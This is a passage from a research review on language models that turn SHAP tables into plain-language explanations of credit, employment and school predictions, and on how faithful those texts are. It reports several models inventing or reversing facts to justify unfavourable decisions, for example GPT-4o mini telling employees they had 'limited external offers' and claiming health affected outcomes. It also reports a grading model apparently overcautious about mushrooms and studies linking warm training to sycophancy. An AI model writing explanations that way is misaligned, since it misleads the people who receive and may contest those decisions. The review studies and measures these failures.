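A sentence of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 0.01^(−1/3), or about 4.6. With the small model Llama 3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

In a test on isolated sentences, the researchers rewrote 47 reasons from narratives by hand to sound unreasonable, and perplexity rose as expected for 42 of them. They then had narrators write from tables in which every direction was reversed. Perplexity should have risen again, because the narrators had to justify absurd effects, but it fell in every run for two of the four narrators. For the other two, it rose in some runs and fell in others.

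This is probably because the narrators gave the most reasonable-sounding justification available, rather than blunt absurdities like the researchers' rewritten sentences. The loan narrative has the same problem. The remark that a lack of savings leaves the applicant with little to fall back on is ordinary, so its perplexity would be low even though it supports a false claim. A true account of why a lack of savings lowered the risk would probably have higher perplexity.

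Perplexity is no better as a score for whole texts, because repetition lowers it and lower scores count as better. For one set of SHAP values, Cedro and Martens measured 4.65 for a repetitive list and 15.10 for a narrative. They also wrote a paragraph of empty statements, such as "the outcome is what it is", which scored 17.37, close to the real narrative.

Their own measures of narrative quality are less vulnerable to this problem, but they do not test faithfulness. One text printed in their paper shows why faithfulness needs testing. GPT-4.1 was explaining a credit decision in which the amount requested raised the risk (+0.13) and the applicant's age, housing, loan length and sex all lowered it. Its text described all five as raising the risk, a direction accuracy of 1 out of 5. The text refers to "smaller negative impacts on the prediction", so the model may have treated negative SHAP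 values as unfavourable to the applicant. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues guard against this confusion by telling the narrator which outcome every effect refers to.

Another approach compares a narrative with one that a person wrote about the same case. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used this method to match each of their 60 hand-written narratives to the GPT-4o narrative about the same prediction, and it matched 42 correctly. BLEURT, an older measure trained to imitate human ratings, matched 29 correctly.

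That shows that the measure can recognise texts about the same case, but it is much worse at detecting errors. When the researchers reversed the tables, average similarity to the human texts fell for every narrator, but only by about 0.01 or less, from about 0.93. A letter that misstates the effect of savings uses nearly the same words as one that gets it right. An average over many letters might reveal a problem, but a single letter's score would reveal very little. The method also needs human-written texts for comparison, and Cedro and Martens point out that these rarely exist.

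### Reversing the table

The reversed tables produced a more important finding about the narrators themselves. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of importance and flipped the sign of each feature's effect, but left the feature values and descriptions alone. Applied to the loan, this would give:

| Feature | Original SHAP value | Reversed SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Loan length (48 months) | +0.14 | −0.03 |
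| Account balance (low) | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| Savings account (none) | −0.03 | +0.14 |

The savings account now looks normal, but a long loan and a low balance have become advantages.

The program still compared the narratives with the original tables, so a narrator that reported the reversed table perfectly would have a direction accuracy of zero. One that made its usual number of mistakes would score at most about 4%. The actual scores were between 15% and 31%, with Mistral Large lowest and GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B highest, so the narrators often replaced the direction in their prompt with the more sensible one.

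The narrators nearly always kept the reversed order of importance, however, and rank accuracy stayed between 1% and 6%. Most people expect a low balance to count against a borrower, but few have a firm view on whether it should rank second or third in importance. The same is presumably true of most language models.

In the student data, the narrators most often restored the original direction for the number of classes a student had failed before. The reversed table showed past failures helping a student to pass, but the narrators wrote that they made passing less likely. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that asking for a reason makes this change more likely, because a narrator that has to justify an unreasonable effect may alter the effect to make the story plausible. This fits the earlier argument that a narrator can write a probable sentence from general knowledge even when the sign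 in the table contradicts it.

The figure of 15 to 31% may be somewhat too high. The extractor is a language model with similar expectations, and it may have assigned a plausible direction to some unclear sentences. The test with shuffled tables cannot rule this out, since it required only one detected error per text. Reversed tables are also implausible throughout, whereas a real table usually contains one or two surprises.

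In this experiment, the narrators' habit made the texts truer because the researchers had corrupted the tables. When the table is correct, the same habit makes the texts less accurate. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a predictor of loan defaults from 32,581 applications and had Phi-2, a very small language model, explain its output. In one audited case, Phi-2 described three of the four main factors as raising the risk when they had lowered it. A single case cannot give an error rate, but they also measured how consistently factors pushed the risk in the same direction. Income pushed it in its more common direction only 53% of the time, so a narrator that relied on a general belief about income instead of reading the table would be wrong for almost half of the applicants.

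### Five narrators on real tables

Van den Bulck and colleagues used the extraction method to find out how often such errors occur with correct tables and whether they affect some groups more than others. They trained one predictor on each of four data sets and linked each prediction to a decision, which was hypothetical in the last three:

- German Credit: applicants with a high predicted risk are refused a loan.
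- A survey of 1,174 private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia: those predicted to quit are refused a promotion.
- Records of 649 Portuguese secondary-school students: those predicted to fail are sent to remedial classes.
- Records of 20,427 American law students: those predicted to fail the bar exam are refused admission to law school.

The study used 100 people from each data set who had received the unfavourable decision. Five language models each wrote a narrative of up to 250 words for every person, based on the three features with the largest SHAP values. The predictors did not use protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health. One version of the language models' prompt included the person's true protected attributes, another withheld them, and a third changed one of them, for instance by presenting a woman as a man, and left everything else the same.

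Comparing these versions helps show what causes any difference between groups. If women receive worse narratives than men because the narrator reacts to the word "female", presenting them as men should remove the difference. If their other features, such as shorter work experience, cause the difference, it should remain whether their sex is swapped or withheld. Van den Bulck and colleagues also compared women presented as men with actual men, so that only the other features differed.

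With the true attributes disclosed, the average scores were:

| Narrator | Values correct (%) | Directions correct (%) | Ranks correct (%) | Directions correct, German Credit only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
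| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |

All five models copied values well but differed widely in how well they reported directions. The two most expensive models did best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.50 per million output tokens, compared with $0.10 for Ministral 14B and $0.30 for GPT-4o mini.

In 86% of the direction errors, the narrator presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models made this error on 51% to 59% of all favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 3%. In the German Credit data set, 43% of the direction errors involved the three odd-looking values, including the missing savings account.

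### Why the narrators got directions wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues found two patterns in the faulty narratives. Sometimes the narrator followed a prior assumption about a feature instead of the table. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, explaining that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". It also tended to put the checking account first in German Credit narratives, regardless of its rank.

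At other times, the narrator seemed to distort features to explain an unfavourable outcome. For a third of the students, all three main features had pushed towards passing, and the prompt offered no obvious reason for the remedial classes. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large presented some of these favourable features as problems, telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini went further and changed the facts, telling employees who had job offers from other companies that they "have had limited external offers", which might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role.

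The claims about limited job offers contradict the employees' own data, so the check can catch them as errors of value. The difficulty behind them is not specific to small models, since anyone would find it hard to write a satisfying explanation of a refusal to someone whose main features all look good. A faithful narrator has to report that the biggest influences were favourable and that the prediction was unfavourable anyway. The base rate or a number of smaller features may have decided the outcome, but a prompt with only three SHAP values does not show which. Including more of the SHAP table in the prompt would at least give the narrator true information to report.

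### Unequal errors

The mistake about work experience did not depend on sex, but it affected women more because 53% of the women in the Saudi data had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the direction of the most important feature correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. A woman who received a letter with this mistake would read that her short experience had held her back, when it had helped her.

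The gap between age groups was similar. GPT-4o mini got the direction of the top feature right for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and about 67% of older employees. When the swapped prompts presented the same younger employees as older, the figure was 32%. The age label therefore did not cause the gap, and hiding it would not have helped.

Withholding the attributes sometimes reduced accuracy. GPT-4o mini changed the facts about outside job offers in 20 of 38 cases when the prompt withheld the attributes, compared with 6 of 38 when it disclosed them. For women, the model's overall value accuracy fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. Van den Bulck and colleagues do not establish why accuracy fell.

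Faithfulness differed significantly between groups or prompt versions in 19 comparisons, after correction for the number of tests. None involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made too few errors for a significant difference to appear.

### Disclaimers and tone

Even faithful models mentioned different things to different groups. In letters to the law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes added a disclaimer that "your gender and race played no role in this decision". The disclaimer was true, since the predictor never received either attribute, but it appeared in 38% of letters to non-white applicants and only 12% of letters to white ones. When the prompt presented the non-white applicants as white, the rate for them fell to 10%, so the model was responding to the stated race.

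The disclaimer competed with the features for space in the 250 words. Every letter still covered the three main features, but letters with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the remaining ones, compared with 23.6% for letters without. For non-white applicants, disclosing the protected attributes reduced this coverage from 28.0% to 14.7%. The effect on any one letter is small because the law predictor used only six features. With three features outside the top three, the drop amounts to about four fewer mentions in every ten letters.

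More harmfully, GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of its narratives for students in poor health and in 2% of those for students in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictor had not used it. Changing good health to bad in the prompt raised the rate of mentions from 2% to 44%. A model trying to tailor its narrative to the reader may well mention the reader's illness, but here this led to false explanations.

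Van den Bulck and colleagues also measured tone, by counting positive and negative words from a standard list:

tone = (positive − negative) / (positive + negative)

GPT-4.1 wrote slightly more positively to girls (0.44) than to boys (0.37). When the prompt presented the girls as boys, the score for the text written to them fell to 0.36. The scores come from a word list designed for product reviews, which counts words such as "risk" as negative even in loan letters, where they are hard to avoid. This makes comparisons between data sets meaningless, but it does not explain a gap that appears when only the sex in the prompt changes.

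### Do better models remove the conflict?

The explanations mostly report directions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got even the odd-looking values in German Credit right, although it was not among the strongest models available when Van den Bulck and colleagues ran their study in October 2026. They expect faithfulness to keep improving.

Release date alone does not determine accuracy. Ministral 14B came out in December 2025 and still got almost a quarter of its directions wrong. The choice of cases matters too. In the 2024 study, an earlier version of Mistral Large got between 98% and almost 100% of directions right, while the December 2025 version got only 89.7% right in the later study. The model probably did not get worse at reading tables. The studies used different prompts and different cases. The earlier one sampled people with good and bad outcomes in equal numbers, but Van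 den Bulck and colleagues sampled only people with unfavourable decisions, for whom every favourable feature goes against the outcome. A bank that tested its narrator on a mixture of approvals and refusals could therefore overestimate the reliability of its refusal letters, the letters people are most likely to contest.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that the conflict is weak in capable models. In the study, nine models turned simple facts about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. Some facts were true, and others had a name or date replaced by a wrong one, which a faithful text should repeat. Faithfulness, scored from 1 to 5, was on average only 0.05 lower for the altered facts. The two largest models scored 4.94 on true facts and 4.92 on altered ones. With a weaker LLM judge (a language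 model that scores texts), the average gap was three to four times larger, so part of an apparent conflict can come from faulty measurement.

The tasks differ in two ways, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with those from the reversed SHAP tables. First, the models often had no strong belief for the altered facts to contradict. When asked to sort the facts into true, altered and entirely invented, the two largest models were right only 52 to 54% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Second, the narrators didn't have to explain the facts, such as why a battle took place in 2013, whereas those in the SHAP experiments had to make sense of each effect. Errors did occur where a model's knowledge was firm. For example, when given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the real date, 1620. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative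 didn't help.

A capable narrator usually reports a surprising effect correctly, but the remaining errors add up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 1.4% of directions wrong, and with three features per letter, that could put a wrong direction in as many as 4% of letters. For GPT-4.1, the share of letters could be almost 17%. A bank that sends thousands of refusals would need to check each one even with the best of the five models. Pratama and Tseng, who used a much weaker narrator, also conclude that instructions in the prompt are necessary but not sufficient, and that a person or a program has to inspect the finished text. Comparing the text with the SHAP table identifies the faulty feature and the type of error, and He and Martens use this information to have the narrative corrected.

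Cost and privacy also limit how much better models can help. A bank may not want to send applicants' financial details to an outside company, and the models small enough to run on its own computers were the least faithful in the study. A better model also doesn't create more space in the letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most accurate directions but also wrote the most disclaimers. Withholding the protected attributes removed most of the differences in content and tone between groups, and left no significant ones for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. However, with 100 people per data set, smaller differences could have gone unnoticed. Withholding the attributes would also prevent the bank from adapting its letters to characteristics such as age.

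### What a perfect score leaves out

All of these scores assume the SHAP table is correct, but another explainer can rank features differently. Pratama and Tseng used both SHAP and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the predictor's behaviour on similar inputs. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but the rank correlation was only 0.43, weak enough that the agreement on order could have been chance. A narrative with perfect rank accuracy against SHAP could therefore score badly against LIME, and comparing the text with either table would not show which one describes the predictor better.

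The check also catches only some kinds of error. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) creates faulty explanations by altering correct ones in ways such as swapping two features, reversing a relationship, omitting a feature and inserting an invented claim. Comparing ranks and directions should catch the first two. An omitted feature shows up only if the researchers also measure completeness, and an invented claim about why a feature matters would pass. The paper also lists unsupported causal claims among the errors language models make without any tampering.

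Van den Bulck and colleagues print a complete letter that illustrates the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it for the German Credit applicant who had asked for a 48-month loan, and it scored 100% on values, directions and ranks. The letter explains that a low checking account balance "signals limited financial cushion". That may be true of borrowers in general, but the SHAP table does not show that the predictor gave the balance weight for that reason. The letter then advises the applicant to ask for a loan closer to 18 months and to build up the balance before applying again. This advice, which is the part the applicant is most likely to act on, is a claim about what the predictor would do with different inputs. The check does not run the predictor on an 18-month loan, so the letter would have received the same score if the advice were wrong.

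## Experiments with prompts and sample texts

The easiest way for a bank to change its letters is to change the narrator's prompt. It can add an instruction, such as to mention every value, or show the narrator a few letters that its own staff wrote. Experiments with both methods help show whether making the text sound better makes it less accurate. In most of these experiments, though, one language model scored texts written by another, and some of the apparent losses in accuracy come from the scoring.

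### Instructions

An early comparison, in *LLMs for XAI*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 put SHAP values for house prices and students' results into words. The researchers tried five prompts. One asked only for a simple narrative, and the others also asked for a conversational tone, for comparisons with the average, for no numbers at all, or for every number. Each model wrote 90 texts about six predictions, covering three features each time. The researchers rated the texts themselves, from 0 to 2:

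| Average score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness (free of errors and misleading statements) | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| Fluency | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Completeness | 1.42 | 1.70 |
| Context-awareness | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Length | 381 | 793 |

The paper gives the lengths in words, but they are probably in characters, since every prompt was meant to keep the text short and 793 words would be implausibly long for three features. In either unit, GPT-4 wrote about twice as much.

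GPT-4 made far fewer errors and was about as fluent, with fluency ratings differing by a total of three points across 90 texts. Its greater accuracy came with longer texts. The published averages pool all five prompts, so they don't show the effect of any one instruction. The context-awareness score also needs careful interpretation, because a text earned full marks by giving added reasons for a feature's effect.

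### The Narrator and the Grader

An instruction to sound natural doesn't specify what the bank considers natural, so the same research group turned to examples. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that imitates three to five sample narratives written by its user. Its two parts, the Narrator and the Grader, both run on GPT-4o. The Narrator receives the features with the largest SHAP values, a note on how to read them, a sentence about what the predictor predicts, and the samples. The Grader scores the Narrator's output.

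Sample texts visibly change what the Narrator writes. Without samples, it wrote that a house's living area "contributes significantly to increasing the price by 16382.07 units". The hand-written samples for the same data rounded such figures to the nearest thousand dollars and called the living space "relatively larger".

The Grader gives four scores:

- **Accuracy (*A*):** 1 if everything the text says about values, contributions and directions matches the SHAP table, otherwise 0. Leaving a feature out does not count as an error.
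- **Completeness (*C*):** 2 if the text gives every feature with its value and direction, 1 if it names every feature but omits some of these details, 0 if a feature is missing.
- **Fluency (*F*):** 0 to 4, for how closely the style matches up to five hand-written samples.
- **Conciseness (*S*):** 0 to 4, calculated from the number of words.

The user can weight the scores. Zytek and colleagues chose weights that let each contribute up to 4 points to a total of 16:

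*G* = 4*A* + 2*C* + *F* + *S*

A text scores 4 for conciseness if it stays within a set number of words per feature. Above that limit, the score falls linearly, reaching 0 at twice the limit. If a bank allows 15 words per feature, a letter about three features has a limit of 45 words. The capable narrator's text about the loan has 57 words, so it scores 4 × (2 − 57/45), or about 2.9.

"Fluency" here means how closely an explanation resembles the sample texts. Zytek and colleagues had planned to measure how natural a text sounds in general, but the users they consulted disagreed too much about style. A narrator that isn't given the samples will therefore almost certainly score low on fluency, however well it writes.

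To test the accuracy score, they compared the Grader's labels with human labels on 50 texts. The labels matched on 48. The Grader passed one of the 16 inaccurate texts and failed one of the 34 accurate ones. However, they had revised its prompt on these same 50 texts until agreement reached at least 95%, so it may do worse on new ones. With earlier versions of the prompt, the Grader often missed a wrong direction if the values were right, which is the error in the false loan narrative.

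The Grader also scored each text five times, and at least four of the five scores agreed for every text. This is evidence that the scores are consistent, but not that they are correct, since the Grader could repeat the same mistake.

### Hiding texts with low scores

Zytek and colleagues also propose using the Grader as a safeguard once a system is in use. If a narrative scores below a threshold, the system would show the usual chart instead. Writing and grading a narrative cost about 0.38 cents.

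Users choose the threshold, but basing it on the total score would be a mistake because accuracy needs its own pass mark. The false loan narrative scores 0 for accuracy, but a shorter version in the bank's style could earn 4 points for each of the other three qualities, for a total of 12. In the experiment, the narratives written from the simplest prompt, with no samples, were all marked accurate but averaged 11.3 because they were long and in the wrong style. A bank that set the threshold at 11.5 could show the false narrative and hide a typical accurate one.

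### What the samples did

The experiment used nine sets of sample texts, written in different styles for four public data sets. The predictors estimated house prices and predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, whether a PDF file contained malware and whether a student would pass. With 169 explanations and 13 versions of the prompt, the Narrator produced 2,197 narratives. These are the Grader's average scores for some of the versions, each out of 4:

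| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| 5 hand-written, 5 generated | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

Five hand-written samples raised fluency by more than a point and lowered accuracy by almost as much, which appears to be a clear tradeoff. Most of the change came with the first sample, and the next four added almost nothing to fluency. Zytek and colleagues suggest that samples complicate the Narrator's task and that some of the hand-written ones may contain errors.

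The generated samples address the second problem. The system writes new narratives based on the hand-written texts and keeps only those that the Grader gives full marks for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and at least 3.5 for conciseness. It then adds these to the hand-written samples in the prompt. This should keep out careless samples written by staff, but it also gives the Narrator examples of what the Grader scores highly. Because GPT-4o writes the samples, selects them and marks the final texts, those texts may score higher without being better.

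### How much of the tradeoff is real?

The loss of accuracy is uneven across the paper's nine sample sets. Seven score between 3.56 and 4.00 for accuracy, but the second mushroom set scores 1.76 and the second PDF set scores 0.

This breakdown does not match the main results. According to its caption, it covers the two best versions of the prompt, both of which scored 3.80 for accuracy in the main results. But the nine accuracy scores in the breakdown average 3.21.

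The published averages and standard deviations for each of the two best versions fit a sample of just 20 texts, five from each of four sets, of which the Grader marked one inaccurate. The four sets appear to be the three house sets and the first mushroom set. The breakdown fits 305 texts from all seven versions that used generated samples. If so, the two best versions were not tested on the two sets where the others lost most of their points, and their lead may not show that they are better. It is fairer to compare versions that were tested on all nine sets. Among those, adding five generated samples to five hand-written ones reduced the number of texts marked inaccurate from 10 to 7 out of 45, which could easily be chance.

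The same arithmetic shows that the apparent tradeoff rests on very few texts. In the breakdown, 39 of the 48 texts marked inaccurate come from the two low-scoring sets. Without those sets, accuracy is about 3.86. For the version with five hand-written samples, the figures fit five inaccurate texts in one set, four in another and one elsewhere. If the first two are the same low-scoring sets, which seems likely, the other seven had one inaccurate text in 35. The same prompt without samples produced none in those seven sets, and a difference of one text is not evidence of a tradeoff.

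Two sets received low marks, but at least some of the marks for the second mushroom set were wrong. SHAP showed that a mushroom's lack of odour and its broad gills both made the predictor more likely to classify it as poisonous. The Narrator reported this correctly, and the Grader gave it 0 for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training makes GPT-4o overcautious about mushrooms. The Grader may also have made the narrators' usual mistake in reverse. People associate a foul smell with poison, so a report that a lack of odour counted towards "poisonous" looks wrong even when it matches the table. A grader that makes this mistake would reject the true statement about the savings account and might accept the false one.

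Samples in the second PDF set use phrases such as "the large total size", but the Grader had no information about how large PDF files usually are. Zytek and colleagues think it may have treated these words as errors because it couldn't verify them. The Narrator had no information about usual sizes either, so the comparisons it made in imitation of the samples were guesses. This is a drawback of using samples, though better inputs would remove it, as with the word "long" in the loan letter. Missing data can't fully explain the score of 0, because the first PDF set also has samples with the word "larger" and scored 4.00 for accuracy.

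Completeness fell too, from 4.00 to 3.29 with five hand-written samples. Zytek and colleagues again blame the Grader for some of the low scores. But one sample in the second PDF set has the phrase "fewer objects" without giving the number. Its writer chose style over detail, perhaps without noticing, and a narrator that copies this style will leave out the number too.

*Explingo* is therefore weak evidence that a capable narrator must give up accuracy to write in a requested style. But when Zytek and colleagues gave the task to a weaker narrator, Mistral 7B, which is small enough to run on a local computer, it scored 3.91 for fluency and 3.81 for conciseness, but only 0.98 for accuracy and 1.64 for completeness. If these figures use the same four-point scale as the rest, about three-quarters of its texts contained an error. The model could imitate the samples as well as GPT-4o did but could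 not reliably read the table, so a letter in the bank's house style may still be wrong about the loan.

### High scores without an explainer

*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) varied more parts of the chain at once. The experiment combined four predictors of a French household's weekly electricity use, three language models as narrators and eight kinds of prompt. The narrator received SHAP values, LIME values or no explainer output. Leaving out combinations that made no sense, the experiment produced 660 texts. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, judged each text from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Each score was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so probabilities of 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 5 produced a score of 4.4.

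The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in scores each choice accounted for:

| Quality | Choice of narrator | SHAP, LIME or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 0% |
| Relevance to lay readers | 25% | 0% |
| Relevance to experts | 50% | 2% |
| Helpfulness | 38% | 0.2% |

The choice of narrator mattered far more than the choice of explainer. Texts based on SHAP averaged 4.53 for accuracy, and texts written without an explainer averaged 4.49. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that explainers add only modest value and that language models can write coherent explanations from context alone.

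The second conclusion is true, but coherence is a poor test of an explanation. When scoring accuracy, the judges had to consider only the information that the narrator had received, and could not penalise missing information. Suppose a narrator receives the loan applicant's details and the predicted risk of 0.62, but no SHAP table. It might write that the 48-month loan, the low balance and the lack of savings pushed the risk up to 62%. Every figure is correct, and nothing in the prompt contradicts the claim about savings, so the text could score 5 for accuracy. That claim would count as an error only if the prompt included the SHAP table, so a narrator without an explainer's output can't lose marks for misreporting it.

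The other scores don't measure faithfulness either. To score relevance to lay readers, the judge played a non-technical user and rated whether the text helped it understand why the predictor had made its forecast. Such a user can tell whether a reason sounds sensible but not whether it is the predictor's reason, as Jacovi and Goldberg's arguments about plausibility would suggest. Plausible reasons are also easy to guess for electricity use, because it tends to be high in cold months and after a week of high use. The researchers chose the subject partly because language models can draw on common knowledge about it. The German Credit dataset, with its odd-looking values, would have been a harder test.

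Three of the study's four predictors were black boxes. The fourth, SARIMAX, is a classical statistical model whose coefficients a specialist can read, and its narrators received all of them. When the black boxes' narrators had no explainer output, only the SARIMAX narrators had any information about how their predictor worked. Yet their texts scored lowest for helpfulness, at 4.12 compared with 4.29 to 4.54 for the others, and no better for accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues call this an "interpretability paradox" and suggest that language models were trained on less text about such coefficients. The judges may also have preferred a simple guess to a technical account partly based on the predictor.

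The large effect of the narrator also needs some qualification. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o scored almost the same for accuracy, at 4.71 and 4.73, while Llama 3 8B scored 4.18, so the effect on accuracy is mainly that a small model did worse than two large ones. DeepSeek-R1 came first by a wide margin on the other three qualities, but it was also one of the judges, and language models tend to favour texts from their own family. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces this bias, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each had a judge from their own family and Llama did not.

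### Samples and reasoning in the same study

The factorial study also tested sample texts, with results similar to *Explingo*'s. Adding four samples to a plain prompt lowered accuracy from 4.70 to 4.33, and adding them to a prompt that told the narrator to think step by step lowered it from 4.71 to 4.13. Helpfulness rose from 4.36 to 4.53 with the plain prompt and from 4.12 to 4.22 with the step-by-step prompt.

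The gain in helpfulness probably came from the content of the samples. The judges scored helpfulness by how well a text let a reader estimate the forecast's accuracy. The sample printed in the paper, about supermarket sales in Madrid, ends by comparing the forecast with the model's typical error, so a narrator that copied this ending would score higher. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the samples came from other subjects, which may have confused the narrators, and nobody checked by hand how many of the lost points reflected real errors. Still, two studies with different judges and data found the same pattern, so a bank should check its letters again whenever it changes its samples.

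Lukassen and colleagues also report that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowers quality, but their comparison is unfair. DeepSeek-R1 reasons step by step anyway, so they did not test it with those prompts, which removed the highest-scoring narrator from their average. When the judges ranked all eight prompts on matching cases, the step-by-step prompt without samples came third, just ahead of the plain prompt. The top-ranked method had the narrator write seven drafts and merge them. It used seven times as many tokens as the plain prompt and raised the average score by only 0.09.

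A better test of a judge would give it texts with known errors. The shuffled SHAP tables that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used on their extractor would show whether a judge's accuracy score falls when the directions are wrong. A stricter rubric could also require the prompt to support every claim about why the predictor did something. Under that rule, a text written without an explainer could describe the applicant and the prediction but would lose points for saying that one caused the other. Lukassen and colleagues caution that their scores measure quality and not usefulness, which their group studied in later work.

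### Writing for a particular audience

A prompt can describe the reader and let the narrator adapt its style, whereas samples teach it only one. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Situated Natural Language Explanations* with prompts for a busy audience and for one that wanted detail. The models explained the answers to 1,000 commonsense questions, without a predictor or SHAP table. One question described ten apples on a tree, three of which fall off, and the answer was that this is a maths problem. For the busy reader, ChatGPT wrote that it involves "counting and determining the new quantity of apples". For the reader who wanted detail, it spelled out the subtraction of 3 from 10.

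The researchers wrote eight types of prompt for each audience. ChatGPT and Cohere's Command model changed the length of their explanations significantly with all eight. Pythia 2.8B did so with two, and Llama 2 7B with none. The finding about small models was soon out of date. A year later, Mistral 7B closely matched the samples in *Explingo*, although it had those texts to imitate and not just a description of the reader.

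Zhu and colleagues also measured how convincing the explanations were. They had another language model, RoBERTa, answer "Is this choice convincing?" with "yes" or "no", and recorded how far each explanation shifted its answer towards "yes". The two larger models' detailed explanations were usually more convincing than their brief ones. The study did not test faithfulness, and Zhu and colleagues note that the models inserted irrelevant material into many explanations. A detailed letter about a loan could persuade more applicants just because the model had added more reasons.

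Newer systems try to adapt the wording without changing the evidence. *Who Are You Explaining To?* stores each medical prediction and its SHAP values in a fixed record, then uses that record to write explanations for patients, clinicians and data scientists. If the patient's text contradicts the clinician's, at least one must contradict the record. Independent judges consistently matched the texts to their intended audiences, and evaluators preferred the texts for patients and clinicians to those of simpler systems. For data scientists, a single prompt that named the audience did better. This may be because data scientists want something close to the SHAP table, which leaves little to adapt. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) had a similar result, though with only seven participants. Laypeople found tailored text clearer than generic text, while doctors saw hardly any difference.

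Describing the audience in a prompt is safer than including personal details about the reader. Health information, for example, led GPT-4o mini to write false explanations for students. A bank can ask for a letter that a layperson will understand without telling the language model the applicant's age or illnesses.

A bank may also want its refusals to sound kind, but research on chat assistants suggests this carries some risk. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models on conversations rewritten in a warmer style. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, as a rejected applicant might. Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style did little or no harm. The study's preprint, Ibrahim,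 Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reports smaller and less consistent losses when models were only prompted to be warm. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the cause. They found that training three small models on similar conversations in their original tone often did at least as much damage as warm training. They blame the mismatch between chat data and test questions, but this does not explain why cold training left Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models largely unharmed. Neither group had models explain a predictor, but one of Shi and colleagues' prompt tests suggests a sensible way to write a refusal. Asking GPT-4o mini for warmth throughout cut its score on trivia questions from 73% to 62%, while a prompt that reserved warmth for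 emotional content and asked for directness about facts produced its best score.

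## Systems that check and revise the text

A bank that finds a wrong direction in a letter can withhold the letter and send a chart instead, as *Explingo*'s threshold rule would do, or it can have the narrator correct the mistake. A system built by He and Martens makes such corrections. Several copies of a language model, each with different instructions, pass a narrative back and forth until it matches the SHAP table. In some versions, one copy works only on the flow of the text, so the experiment also gives evidence on whether better flow reduces accuracy.

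### One sentence through the loop

The false loan narrative claimed that the lack of a savings account had raised the applicant's risk, because it would leave them "with little to fall back on". In He and Martens' system, the sentence would go through these steps:

1. The *evaluator* checks the narrative against the SHAP table with a version of Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' extraction method. It reports an error in the sign of "savings account".
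2. The *critic* looks up the correct sign and tells the narrator to change the effect from raising the risk to lowering it.
3. The *coherence agent*, which is optional, reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP table. It suggests changes to the flow, such as a different linking word or a new place for a sentence.
4. The *narrator* receives its original instructions, the SHAP table, its last version and all the feedback. It rewrites the text but must leave alone anything the feedback does not mention.
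5. The evaluator checks the new version, and the loop starts again.

The corrected sentence might be "Having no savings account lowered your risk slightly." The remark about having little to fall back on would then no longer make sense. The error reports do not cover added reasons, so a narrator that followed its instructions strictly could keep the remark and produce a contradictory explanation.

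### What revision fixed

He and Martens tested the loop on 100 narratives, 20 each about students' exams, football awards, German Credit applications, diabetes and strokes. Each narrative covered four features. An older DeepSeek model had written the whole set four times, and the researchers used the least accurate set to leave room for improvement. The narrator could rewrite each text twice. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the results were:

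| Agents working with the narrator | Ranks correct (%) | Directions correct (%) | Values correct (%) | Unfaithful narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts, before revision | 90.5 | 95.8 | 99.0 | 30 |
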